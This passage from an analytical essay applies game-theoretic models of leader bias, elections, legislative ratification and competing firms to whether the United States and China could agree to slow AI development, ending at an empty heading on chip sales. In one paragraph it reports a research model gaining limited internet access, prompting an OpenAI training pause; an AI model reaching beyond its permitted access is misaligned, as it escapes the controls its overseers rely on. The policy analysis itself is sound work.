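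Elections complicate this by giving leaders a reason to care about the next term. *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits, and the Sustainability of Peace* (Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi, 2017) models war as a repeated prisoner's dilemma between leaders who count only part of its costs. Suppose each country has wealth of 100, a surprise attack captures 40 percent of the rival's wealth, fighting costs 20 percent of a country's own, and leaders count half of that cost. If the countries themselves decided, peace would last if they valued a payoff next period at least 50 percent as much as the same payoff today. Leaders who cannot lose office would have to value it at least 75 percent as much for peace to last.

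If voters always re-elect a leader who keeps the peace and always dismiss one who attacks, and holding office is worth 20 per period, the required figure falls back to 50 percent. If office is worth more, peace is easier to sustain between these biased leaders than between two single players. Conconi and Sahuguet (2009) reached a similar result in *Policymakers' Horizon and the Sustainability of International Cooperation*, finding that cooperation is easier between leaders who must seek re-election than between leaders who stay in office forever.

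A binding term limit removes this incentive, so in the model an American president in a second term behaves like an autocrat who cannot lose office. In an earlier study of 177 countries since 1816, Conconi and colleagues found that pairs of democracies fought less than other pairs, unless at least one leader could not run again. Democratic pairs with such a leader were as prone to conflict as pairs that included an autocracy. Conconi and colleagues built the model to explain these findings, so the findings are not an independent test of it. How the model applies to AI also depends on what voters punish. If they would dismiss a president sooner for falling behind China than for taking risks, the prospect of re-election would encourage racing.

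Foreign governments can use elections too. *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (McGillivray and Smith, 2000) considers a threat to stop cooperating only until the offending leader leaves office. In its standard example, two single players cooperate if they value the next period at least half as much as the present. If holding office is worth 3, a leader whom citizens can easily remove needs to value the next period only a quarter as much as the present, because breaking the agreement also ends the leader's career. Cooperation resumes under the successor, whereas once the grim trigger in the RAND game is set off, the countries never stop racing. In an AI race, however, this helps only if the country replaces its leader before the decisive system arrives.

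Some leaders sign agreements because they expect to leave office. *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties* (Harstad and Kessler, 2024) studies environmental treaties under governments that want future policies to be sustainable but are tempted to consume more while in office. It finds that more countries sign than if governments' preferences were consistent over time, especially where politics is unstable and polarised. A cautious president who expects a reckless successor might sign an AI treaty to restrict what the successor can do. *Re-election and Renegotiation* studies talks in which one government may lose an election and its successor may renegotiate the deal. It finds that expected turnover can help the negotiations or make them fail.

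### When bargaining fails without bias

A structural theorist can reply that AI agreements face a more basic obstacle: if neither country can verify or enforce a slowdown, negotiations can fail even between perfectly representative leaders. One of Jackson and Morelli's own examples supports this. A country with wealth of 25 is certain to win a war against a country with wealth of 20. War destroys a tenth of each country's wealth, and the winner takes 40 percent of the loser's. With an enforceable treaty, the poorer country can prevent the war by paying the richer one between 5.5 and 10. Without one, the richer country can take the money and attack anyway. Attacking would stop being profitable only if it had received at least 11, and the poorer country will not pay more than the 10 it would lose in a war.

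A payment can also make matters worse by strengthening the country that receives it. In another of their examples, a payment of 8 keeps the peace, but a payment of 10 raises the recipient's chance of victory from about 50 to 75 percent and leads to war. Giving China advanced chips in return for a slowdown would be similarly risky, because the chips would improve its chances if it broke the agreement. Tariff relief would improve those chances less directly.

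Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that preventive wars, preemptive attacks and other failures of commitment share a mechanism, and this explanation does not require a biased leader. Abraham and colleagues point out that the threat of punishment works only if a country can detect that its rival has broken the agreement. As long as inspectors cannot check what happens inside AI laboratories, a model that treats each country as a single player may already predict that a deal will fail, in which case adding biased leaders would not change the prediction.

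Better verification would make leaders' bias more important. If both countries could enforce a slowdown, the single-player model would predict that they could agree on terms, but strong bias on both sides could make that prediction wrong. By the four-part test, bias only moves a threshold when leaders choose a pace of development. It removes an equilibrium when they bargain over an enforceable deal. When they face re-election, it can reverse the usual expectation that players with a longer future cooperate more easily.

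Including all this makes a model only slightly more complex, since a biased leader requires one extra number per country and an election perhaps two or three more. But the modeller has to keep the country's payoffs alongside the leader's, because the leader's payoffs alone aren't enough to tell whether a failed deal was a loss for the country.

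## Whether domestic constraints help or block an AI agreement

A leader who wants a slowdown may be unable to deliver one, because other people at home have to approve it or carry it out. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain with each other abroad and each has to win approval for the result at home. He used "ratification" for any decision needed to endorse or implement a deal, whether or not anyone votes on it. If a government promises the International Monetary Fund an austerity programme and the country's labour unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed. The process need not be democratic. In 1930, for example, Japan's military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty.

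A country's win-set is the set of international agreements its domestic ratifiers would accept. Ratifiers can only say yes or no, because changing the text would reopen the talks with the other country. So they compare the deal with having no deal, and may accept a deal they dislike if no deal seems worse. Two countries can agree only if their win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely.

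Domestic divisions can help countries cooperate, as they did in Putnam's main example, a 1978 summit in Bonn. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of national output, Japan promised to aim for 7 percent growth, and the United States promised to remove controls on domestic oil prices. Each policy already had supporters inside its own government who had been losing the argument, and foreign pressure helped them win. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt publicly resisted a stimulus that he privately wanted. In a model with one player per country, Germany either wants the stimulus and needs no summit, or opposes it and needs compensation. By the same logic, a Chinese offer to limit AI development could strengthen American officials who already want limits, and an American offer could do the same in Beijing.

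### How a legislature can improve a deal or prevent one

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator's power often rests on "a manifest inability to make concessions". A president who can truthfully say that Congress would reject a proposal has less need to argue about its merits. During talks over the Panama Canal, for example, the American secretary of state warned several times that the treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. Schelling's conjecture, as political scientists call it, is the idea that a negotiator who is constrained at home gets a better deal.

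Suppose two countries would gain a total of 100 from mutual restraint in AI, and their leaders would split it equally if they could sign an agreement without legislative approval. The table shows what happens if legislatures reject any deal that gives their country less than a minimum share.

| Least the first country's legislature accepts | Least the second country's legislature accepts | Result |
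|---|---|---|
| No minimum | No minimum | 50 each |
| 60 | No minimum | 60 for the first country, 40 for the second |
| 60 | 40 | 60 for the first country, 40 for the second |
| 60 | 50 | No deal |

By insisting on 60, the first legislature wins its country an extra 10 as long as the second country's legislature accepts 40. If the second legislature insists on 50, the demands add up to 110 and both countries lose the whole gain.

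Treating each country as a single player and raising what it gets without a deal would not reproduce these results. If the first country could get 60 on its own, the two countries would have only 40 left to share, and splitting that equally would give the first country 80 instead of 60. If the countries could get 60 and 50 on their own, they would be right to refuse a deal worth 100, since having no deal would be worth 110 to them together. When legislatures cause the refusal, the countries lose the 100 a deal would have given them.

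The voting rule matters as well. In another of Putnam's examples, 45 percent of the ratifiers would accept only agreement A, 45 percent would accept only agreement B, and 10 percent would accept either. Each agreement has 55 percent support, so a majority would ratify either one. If 90 percent would accept only A and 10 percent would accept either, only A could pass. Under simple majority rule, then, the divided country gives its negotiator more agreements to choose from. But if ratification takes a two-thirds vote, as it does for treaties in the US Senate, the divided country would ratify neither agreement, while the more united one would still ratify A.

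Domestic ratification also creates a second way for a country to break a promise. Putnam separates voluntary defection, in which a government cheats for its own gain, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot get a promise approved at home. The race models contain only voluntary defection. In the repeated RAND game, a country that sees its rival accelerate responds by racing permanently, even if the rival's president wanted to keep the agreement and lost a vote. Inspectors might tell Beijing that American laboratories had sped up, but they could not easily determine whether the president could have prevented this.

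### When tied hands stop helping

Formal models of Schelling's conjecture generally allowed for a domestic constraint on only one side until *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar 2001) modelled constraints on both. If one negotiator's constraint is high and the other's is low or medium, the first gets a better deal than if neither were constrained, and the second gets a worse one. With incomplete information, the opposite can happen. In one equilibrium, delay leaves both sides worse off than if neither were constrained.

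A hidden domestic constraint can backfire. Suppose two countries are dividing 100, and the second country makes one final offer. The first country will accept 50 if its legislature is compliant but needs 60 if its legislature is strict, and the second country cannot tell which it is. An offer of 60 always succeeds and leaves the second country with 40. An offer of 50 leaves it with 50 but fails if the legislature is strict. The second country should therefore offer 60 only if it thinks the chance of a strict legislature is above 20 percent. If it thinks the chance is 10 percent, it will offer 50, and a first country with a strict legislature will reject the offer and get nothing.

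A negotiator constrained by a legislature can say so, but one with a compliant legislature would make the same claim. Putnam quotes a British diplomat who called such complaints "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation". The difficulty of proving domestic opposition probably favours the United States over China, because senators vote and speak in public. Chinese negotiators who cite internal opposition have less evidence to offer, even when they are telling the truth.

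In Putnam's account, ratifiers have no effect if they prefer every possible deal to no deal. Humphreys reaches a different conclusion in *Strategic Ratification* by letting ratifiers think ahead. Two negotiators take turns making offers, and a ratifier can reject an offer that both have accepted, in the hope of a better one next round. Everyone in the model prefers any deal to no deal, and prefers a given deal sooner rather than later.

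A patient ratifier can then help its own negotiator. Suppose the countries are dividing 100 and each negotiator values a payoff next round at 90 percent of its value now. Without a ratifier, the country that receives the first offer gets about 47. With a ratifier who receives a small part of the country's share and values a payoff next round at 95 percent, the country gets about 66, because the other country has to offer enough to stop the ratifier from waiting. The ratifier makes no difference if it is no more patient than the negotiator or has no stake in how the countries divide the gains. It is hard to say whether the Senate would be more patient than a president in talks about AI, where every month of delay may bring the decisive system closer.

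Humphreys finds that more hawkish ratifiers generally help their negotiator more, as long as they still prefer every deal to none. But a ratifier can hurt both countries by caring about an issue on which the negotiators agree. In one example, neither negotiator wants a concession on that issue, but the ratifier does. One negotiator concedes to win the ratifier over, which lowers that negotiator's payoff from 10 to 9.7 and the other's from 9 to 8.3. In an AI treaty, this might happen if senators insisted on settling an unrelated trade dispute in the same text. The exceptions to Schelling's conjecture in this model require very impatient negotiators and a narrow range of sensible compromises.

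### Why audience costs can drop out while bias remains

A leader may face an audience cost, which is a domestic penalty for backing down or for accepting a given deal. Liu models audience costs together with political bias, a leader's skewed share of the gains and losses from conflict. In that model, only bias affects whether two countries could ever be certain of avoiding war.

In the model, two states dispute a resource of size 1. Each leader knows how well their own country would do in a war but not how well the other country would do. A mediator asks both leaders to report their strength and proposes a division based on the reports. Leaders and citizens in both countries have to prefer the division to war. The argument then runs as follows:

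1. The mediator wants no chance of war, so no report can lead to one. A report can affect only the deal.
2. A leader's strength in war does not change how much the leader values a given deal. Strong and weak leaders therefore all make whichever report brings the best deal after audience costs, and they end up with the same payoff.
3. That payoff has to satisfy the strongest possible leader, who expects the most from fighting.
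4. The strongest possible leaders of both countries may face each other, so the resource has to be large enough to satisfy both of them and their citizens.

For each country, W is the payoff the strongest leader expects from war, V is the payoff its citizens expect from war, and γ is the leader's weight in domestic politics. A settlement that rules out war can exist only if the sum of γW + (1 − γ)V across the two countries is at most 1. Audience costs do not enter this condition because leaders incur them only in peace, while W and V are payoffs from war. Bias affects the condition by changing W.

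For example, suppose the strongest leader in each country expects a 65 percent chance of winning the whole resource, and war causes each country a loss worth 0.2 of it. Both can be that optimistic because neither knows the other's strength. Unbiased leaders and their citizens expect 0.45 from war, so the two countries together need 0.9 of the resource to accept peace, and a settlement is possible. If both leaders bear only a quarter of the loss, they expect 0.6, while their citizens still expect 0.45. With equal weight for leaders and citizens, each country then needs 0.525. The total is 1.05, which is more than the whole resource, so no settlement can rule out war.

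Liu's condition shows whether peace would be certain under some level of audience costs, possibly zero, so it can hold even when a leader's actual audience costs are too large to allow a deal. In the example with unbiased leaders, suppose one of them would lose 0.2 by accepting any deal. That leader needs a share of 0.65 and the other country needs 0.45, so they cannot agree even though the condition holds. Audience costs also matter if the negotiators will tolerate some risk of war, because that risk can then vary with what a leader claims.

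If the same reasoning applies to an AI race as to war, a model of whether any settlement could prevent a race needs to include biased leaders but can leave out audience costs. Leaving out audience costs would be a mistake in a model of whether a particular president will sign.

### Hawks who gain votes by refusing

Melnick and Smith (2022) point out in *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections* that few international agreements go through formal ratification. Voters can still constrain a leader who wants to stay in office. In the paper's model, a foreign power offers a deal to a country led by either a hawk or a dove. The country then holds an election, and the winner can try to renegotiate. The country can concede 0, 1/3 or 2/3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The dove would accept any of these to get an agreement, but the hawk would rather have no deal than concede 2/3.

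If there is no deal by election day, the foreign power will later get a concession of two-thirds from a dove but only one-third from a hawk, so voters who look ahead have a reason to prefer the hawk. If a hawk in office signs the one-third deal before the election, neither candidate can improve on it later, and the hawk loses that electoral advantage. A hawk who cares enough about staying in office will therefore reject the deal, even though both countries would gain from it.

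With the paper's illustrative numbers, refusing the deal raises the hawk's chance of re-election by 33 percentage points. If the periods before and after the election count equally and the candidates would otherwise be evenly matched, the hawk refuses when holding office is worth at least about four times as much as one period of the deal.

The result depends on how voters judge their leaders. Voters who reward past performance would credit the hawk for signing the one-third deal, so the hawk signs it. If voters look ahead instead, a hawk may even accept the two-thirds deal before the election, because a hawk, unlike a dove, can credibly threaten to leave the deal afterwards and so renegotiate the concession down to nothing.

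A foreign power may prefer to wait until after an election, hoping to negotiate with a more conciliatory leader. It may also doubt that a deal will survive. Iran had reason to doubt this after Donald Trump campaigned against the nuclear agreement signed under President Obama and withdrew from it in 2018. The 2028 US presidential election could give Beijing similar reasons to delay an AI agreement. President Trump cannot run again, so a refusal to agree could benefit him electorally only by helping his party's next candidate.

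### Who would have to approve a deal between Washington and Beijing

In the United States, whether domestic constraints block an AI agreement depends on its legal form. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can block it. A president can avoid that vote by signing an executive agreement, but the next president can then leave more easily. Congress could also limit AI through an ordinary law, for which the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate. The American win-set might therefore include an agreement as a law but not as a treaty.

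In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress formally ratifies treaties, but the Communist Party leadership makes the decision. In Putnam's broad sense, the ratifiers would also include anyone able to obstruct an agreement in practice, such as the military, the ministries or provincial governments that have invested in data centres. Outsiders can only guess how far any of them could obstruct it.

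AI is unpopular with Americans. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*, 26 percent of voters have positive feelings about it and 46 percent have negative ones. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, reports that 56 percent of voters in an NBC exit poll for that election said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, and that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. Political groups that favour AI safety or oppose the industry spent $44.4 million, while the industry's allies spent $27.9 million.

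Analysts disagree about how much AI affected the result. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits the Democratic victories partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. In Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks AI did not decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The exit poll does not resolve the disagreement, because a voter who called AI a major factor might have chosen the same party anyway.

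These figures are also weak evidence that people support an agreement with China. People may vote against a data centre because they fear higher electricity bills, or dislike AI because it threatens their jobs, and still want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI.

An AI law would be easier to pass in the new Senate than a treaty. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 seats. Voting together, they would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes for a law and 11 to reach 67 for a treaty. He thought a law with tough safety standards and mandatory testing was likely to pass in early 2027, although President Trump would have to sign it.

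In Putnam's basic model, the negotiator wants only a deal that people at home will like. The United States may now have a Congress that is more willing to accept restraint than its president, who turned down calls to work with China on AI safety a month before the election. Even if the Senate would ratify a wider range of agreements, there will be no treaty if the president will not negotiate one.

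Congress has other ways to pressure the president, including investigations, spending negotiations and blocking nominees (Franzen, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026). In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale predicts more congressional oversight and enforcement, and advises companies to make sure that their voluntary commitments are consistent with what they tell Congress and regulators. Public hearings could give foreign governments some of the information about American laboratories that an agreement would require, though much less than inspections would.

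Schelling's conjecture concerns ratifiers who demand more for their country, but voters who want restraint for its own sake can weaken their negotiator. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. If the United States is going to slow down anyway, China has less reason to offer anything in return.

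In the RAND example, if American law prevented acceleration and Chinese leaders expected the law to last, China might hold back too. It does better by holding back when the danger is 2, so both countries restrain themselves without a treaty. When the danger is 1, China races alone and the United States gets a payoff of 3.4.

### Models of AI agreements without ratifiers

Work on AI agreements has mostly left out the people who would have to approve them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models a race between two states or blocs that can stay in an agreement or defect, and looks for the kind of agreement that would give the first defector the smallest advantage. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) weighs the signatory states' incentives without a formal model, and suggests that such a model could treat the most important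 nations as rational actors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would make the United States and China the first members of its governing council. It argues that having few parties makes the agreement more flexible. However, each party may contain several bodies that can block the agreement.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) contains a more detailed game, in which countries propose, join and comply with an agreement, and later restart development. The paper assumes how much each country values each outcome, and says that it does not solve for a joint equilibrium of domestic laboratories and governments. Roussel and colleagues also leave domestic politics to future work. There still seems to be no formal model of an AI agreement in which a senate, a party leadership or an electorate can refuse the deal.

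Including domestic actors changes a model's answer only in some cases. If a legislature's minimum terms are known and the other country can meet them, the legislature affects only the terms of the deal. By the four-part test, a modeller asking whether the countries will agree can then leave it out. If the two legislatures' minimums conflict, they block an agreement that both leaders would have signed. Uncertainty about what a legislature will accept can turn the bargaining advantage of being constrained by it into a disadvantage, and voters who look ahead can make a hawkish leader refuse a deal that would benefit both countries.

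Ratifiers also give a treaty designer more options, such as choosing the deal's legal form, timing it around elections, or adding terms that win over reluctant ratifiers. Putnam describes opponents of higher oil prices who would change their votes in return for more jobs in export industries. Their own government could not create those jobs alone, but a foreign government could help by stimulating its own economy. An AI agreement might win over some senators in the same way if China agreed to buy more from their states.

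Renewal could also work differently once a model includes ratifiers. *Agreements Have a Clock* notes that repeated renewal could make agreement easier, because countries that expect to keep dealing with each other have more reason to cooperate. But if each renewal needs a domestic vote, it gives the deal another chance to fail. An agreement with a 90 percent chance of surviving each vote has only a 59 percent chance of surviving five. A treaty designer who expected domestic opposition might therefore let the agreement continue automatically unless a country voted to leave.

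## Firms that choose separately from the state

A government that wins approval for an AI agreement at home still has to make companies comply with it. Abraham and colleagues leave this problem out by assuming that companies follow their country's priorities. But the leading American developers are private companies that compete with each other for customers, investors and staff. An accident would harm many people besides a company's owners, so the company may want to develop AI faster than its government would choose.

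### Two companies in one country

Two states can sustain mutual restraint in the RAND example with A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.3 and c = 2. Suppose the players are instead two companies in one country that value coming first as highly as the states did and have the same chances. Each company bears only a tenth of the harm from acceleration, so its c is 0.2.

| This player | Its rival | Payoff to a state (c = 2) | Payoff to a company (c = 0.2) |
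|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated | Baseline | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Baseline | Baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 4 | 5.8 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 2.4 | 4.2 |

If one company holds back, its competitor gets 6 by holding back too and 7.4 by accelerating, so it accelerates. Each company also accelerates if the other does, so both end up with 5.8 instead of 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but the companies lose little from it because other people in the country bear 1.6 of the harm.

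The companies race because they receive a larger share of the gains than of the harm. If each also received only a tenth of the first-mover advantage, it would gain 0.16 and lose 0.2 by accelerating alone, so restraint would be stable again.

A modeller could reproduce the race with the United States as a single player by setting c to 0.2, the value a leader with a political bias of 10 would perceive. But this would work only if that player had a foreign rival. If China gave up on advanced AI, two American companies could still race each other, which a model that treats the United States as one player would miss.

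Adding companies to the model also lets it include government policy. If the government fines any company that accelerates, a fine above 1.4 makes restraint a company's better choice when its competitor is cautious, and a fine above 1.6 makes it the better choice even when the competitor races. Making both companies pay for the harm, whichever of them accelerated, works less well. Each would have to pay for more than 80 percent of the harm before mutual restraint became an equilibrium, so together they would pay for more than all of it. Even then, mutual racing would remain an equilibrium, because a company that held back alone would still have to pay.

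The two-state model describes a country whose government chooses when to impose such a fine. When c is 2, the American government wants its companies to accelerate if China does and hold back if it doesn't. Without the fine, the companies accelerate whatever China does, so a Chinese offer to pause would not slow them down.

The number of companies matters for agreements too. If a foreign government sincerely promises restraint and each of its five companies has an independent 95 percent chance of obeying, the chance that all five obey is 77 percent. In the RAND game with c = 2, a country does better to hold back only if its rival is more than 80 percent likely to hold back, so it would race even against a government it trusts completely. Inspectors would have to check the companies as well as the government's intentions.

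### Models with companies, regulators and users

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Each developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, which harms everyone. An outside party, such as a government or a cloud company, can change the price of computing power for all developers or for just one.

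Cheaper computing power can make AI safer or more dangerous. The effect depends on how quickly safety (α) and performance (β) improve with extra computing power, and on how much harder safety becomes as performance rises (θ). If the developers are identical, a lower price reduces safety when θ is greater than α/β. For example, if α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles its computing power for both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by about 29 percent when θ is 2, such as from 9:1 to about 6.4:1. When θ is 0.5, the odds improve by about 19 percent.

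A large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because its competitors can no longer keep up and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. Smaller subsidies can do harm, even when they go to the more cautious developer. Jensen and colleagues first define a cautious developer as one that believes safety is harder to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the other developer thinks safety is trivially easy, subsidising the cautious developer is better than subsidising the other. But subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more cautious often lowers safety. When developers are instead cautious because they would lose more in a disaster, subsidising the less cautious one is better in many cases, since the cautious one would not cut safety as much to compete.

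Jensen and colleagues got these results by solving the model by computer for many sets of numbers, so they do not present them as proofs. A model with two states as its only players cannot produce these results, because no authority in it sets prices for both. Even a government with that power might not use it for safety, since, as Jensen and colleagues point out, countries may regulate too little in order to beat their rivals.

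Other models make the regulator a player with its own interests. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) study a game between developers, regulators and users. The game comes from evolutionary game theory, in which higher-earning strategies spread as players copy each other. With their numbers, a developer earns 4 when people adopt its product, and making the product safe costs 0.5. A strict regulator fines an unsafe developer 1.5. The regulator also earns 4 from adoption, perhaps through taxes on sales, and being strict costs it 0.5.

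If users trust AI whatever the regulator does, developers choose safety only when the regulator is strict, because safety then earns them 3.5 instead of 2.5. But when developers are safe, the regulator earns 4 by being lenient and 3.5 by being strict. If the regulator is lenient, developers do better by being unsafe. Rewarding the regulator for catching unsafe developers gives it a reason to be strict, but only while some developers are unsafe.

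If users adopt AI only when they know the regulator is strict, a lenient regulator earns nothing, so strict regulation and safe development become an equilibrium. That equilibrium fails if strictness costs the regulator 5, which is more than it earns from adoption.

Buscemi and colleagues also had language models play all the roles. Making trust conditional on strict regulation encouraged safe development when GPT-4o played them, but led to low trust when Mistral Large did. Since the result depended on the language model, the simulations are weak evidence about real regulators and companies.

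Users need a way to find out what regulators and developers are doing. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir et al., 2025) adds journalists and other commentators, who can either pay to investigate or make a recommendation without investigating. Suppose an uninformed recommendation is wrong half the time, and a commentator gains 2 in reputation by being right and loses 2 by being wrong. Investigating is then worthwhile if it costs less than 2. If commentators investigate developers and users follow their advice, unsafe developers sell nothing, so developers do better by being safe even under a lenient regulator. The paper calls this a form of "soft" regulation.

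A two-state model can't represent a policy of supporting investigative journalism. But neither game includes a foreign rival, so neither can show whether a regulator would stay strict if its government feared losing to China.

### Agreements between companies and states

Some proposals rely on giving companies reasons to join an agreement voluntarily, because no world government can fine companies in both the United States and China. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies. They think ordinary arms control will not work for AI because its civilian and military uses look almost the same, and inspectors who could tell them apart would also learn commercial and military secrets. Members of the cartel would instead make military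 AI recognisable, for example with digital watermarks or separate hardware, and refuse to supply advanced military AI to countries that did not follow the same standards.

Vaynman and Volpe argue that companies would join the cartel for commercial reasons. Governments buy a lot of AI and can require suppliers to meet the cartel's standards. American chemical companies took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. In the two-company example, losing government contracts worth more than 1.6 would deter a company from accelerating just as well as a fine of that size. A two-state model leaves out this pressure because it contains no companies that could lose business.

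The proposed cartel would not slow development, since members could develop AI as fast as before once they had marked their military systems. It would work only if nobody could gain a large or lasting advantage by cheating and the first to reach AGI could not eliminate its adversaries. If coming first is worth as much as some advocates of racing believe, the cartel would fail when countries most needed an agreement.

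Companies might also pay for an agreement themselves. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes an organisation that helps AI laboratories share computing power and data. It would charge a fee equal to the expected harm from the resulting acceleration and spend the money on safety research. Kapelko starts from Tan's model, in which developers may deploy AI even when they expect a loss. If developing the AI costs 1, each player loses 10 in a disaster and the second company gets a quarter of the market, they may still do so until the chance of safe deployment reaches 95 percent.

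Kapelko shows that the fees can eventually pay for that improvement in safety if the research does not also make AI more capable. If too much of the research does make AI more capable, arranging more deals doesn't solve the problem. Laboratories might also find a partner through the organisation once, then deal with that partner directly to avoid the fee. Excluding them from later deals would deter this if those deals were valuable enough.

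A government could remove the problem of independent companies by taking over AI development. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare such a national project with lightly regulated private development. They think private development makes misuse by dangerous people more likely, while a national project makes war and lasting authoritarian rule more likely. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases. They also expect governments to intervene more as AI becomes more important to the economy and the military, so a model with one player per country may become more accurate over time.

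### The order to withdraw two models

In September 2025 Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume on the AGI race, wrote that the American government had only limited influence over the private AI sector. In June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models.

An executive order on 2 June invited developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get American approval before letting foreign nationals use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so the requirement amounted to a worldwide shutdown. According to Lawfare, this was the first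 time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

Anthropic complied with the order, as a model in which companies carry out national policy predicts. A model in which companies choose separately predicts the same if the penalty for disobeying is large enough, so the case doesn't favour either model. It does show that the American government can stop a company from offering a finished product. It provides less evidence about the pace of development, because the order restricted who could use the two AI systems but did not forbid Anthropic to train better ones.

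The government's own behaviour is harder to explain as that of a single player with consistent goals. President Trump had delayed an earlier version of the executive order because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). His administration then ruled out licensing, and soon afterwards blocked two of the country's best models. Two weeks later, the Commerce Secretary allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Both models were available again on 1 July.

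One possible explanation is that officials changed their estimate of the danger. The Center for American Progress traces the executive order to Anthropic's announcement in April that Mythos was capable of serious hacking. A single-player model could represent this as an increase in c. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports that the cause of the shutdown is disputed. Some say Anthropic provoked it by giving a South Korean telecoms company a powerful version of the model without asking the White House first. Others think the order continued a quarrel over the limits Anthropic wanted to place on the Pentagon's use of its AI. If the second group is right, a model would need to include the relationship between the administration and one particular company.

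The government also influenced OpenAI without a similar order. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From laissez faire to licensing* (2026) quotes the company as objecting to this kind of process as "the long-term default". OpenAI complied despite its disagreement, as a two-state model assumes companies will.

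A foreign government deciding whether to trust an American promise would want to know what power Washington has over American companies and what rules govern its use. In October 2026 the administration still had not published its framework for examining models, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*, found it unclear which models the framework covered. Beijing could see that Washington was able to restrict American companies, but it could not tell when Washington would do so.

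China's government has shown similar power over its technology companies. In November 2020, regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. The dispute was about financial regulation, so the case is only indirect evidence that Beijing could enforce a limit on AI training.

### Companies that pause without an order

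Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would give the company time to improve security and alignment (how reliably the AI behaves as intended). Smaller-scale research continued.

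Neither model, in its simplest form, predicts this delay. A company that only carries out national policy would have waited for the government to ask, and a company in a prisoner's dilemma would not have delayed at all. But the delay may have had little effect on the race. In a December 2026 response, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

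A company may accept a delay if it is short enough to have little effect on its chance of coming first. In the two-company example, holding back lowers that chance by 20 percentage points, whether the competitor races or holds back. If holding back lowered it by only 1 point, the company would gain 0.08 by accelerating and lose 0.2 from the added harm, so it would hold back when its competitor did.

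This calculation assumes the short delay would prevent as much harm as the longer one. If the short delay prevented only a twentieth as much, the company's share would be 0.01, and the company would accelerate. Whether Anthropic's decision reduces the danger therefore depends mainly on what it does with the six weeks. Better security could prevent the theft of a model even if the model arrives only a few days later.

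OpenAI's pauses are easier to explain by the company's own interests. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it said it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. OpenAI had already announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August.

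A company has good reason to stop if an accident could destroy its own business. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) studies a race with this kind of risk. In each round, unsafe development earns a company more than safe development, whatever its competitor does. The company that makes the most progress wins a prize of 100, but the risks it has taken may then wipe out both the prize and its earlier earnings. A winner that has earned 50 but faces a 40 percent chance of losing everything because of unsafe development has an expected total of 90, while a winner that has earned 30 and faces no risk has a total of 130.

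In that game the winner bears the whole loss, but in the RAND game most of the harm from a company's acceleration can fall on other people. A company may therefore pause to fix a problem that threatens its business and still take too much risk with everyone else's safety. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, which is too short to show whether the company would have remained cautious while a competitor overtook it.

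A model with one player per country also misrepresents what foreign governments could do about these pauses. China cannot bargain with Washington for a delay that Anthropic has already chosen, and it cannot count on the delay lasting if Anthropic can end it without asking Washington.

### Selling chips to the rival

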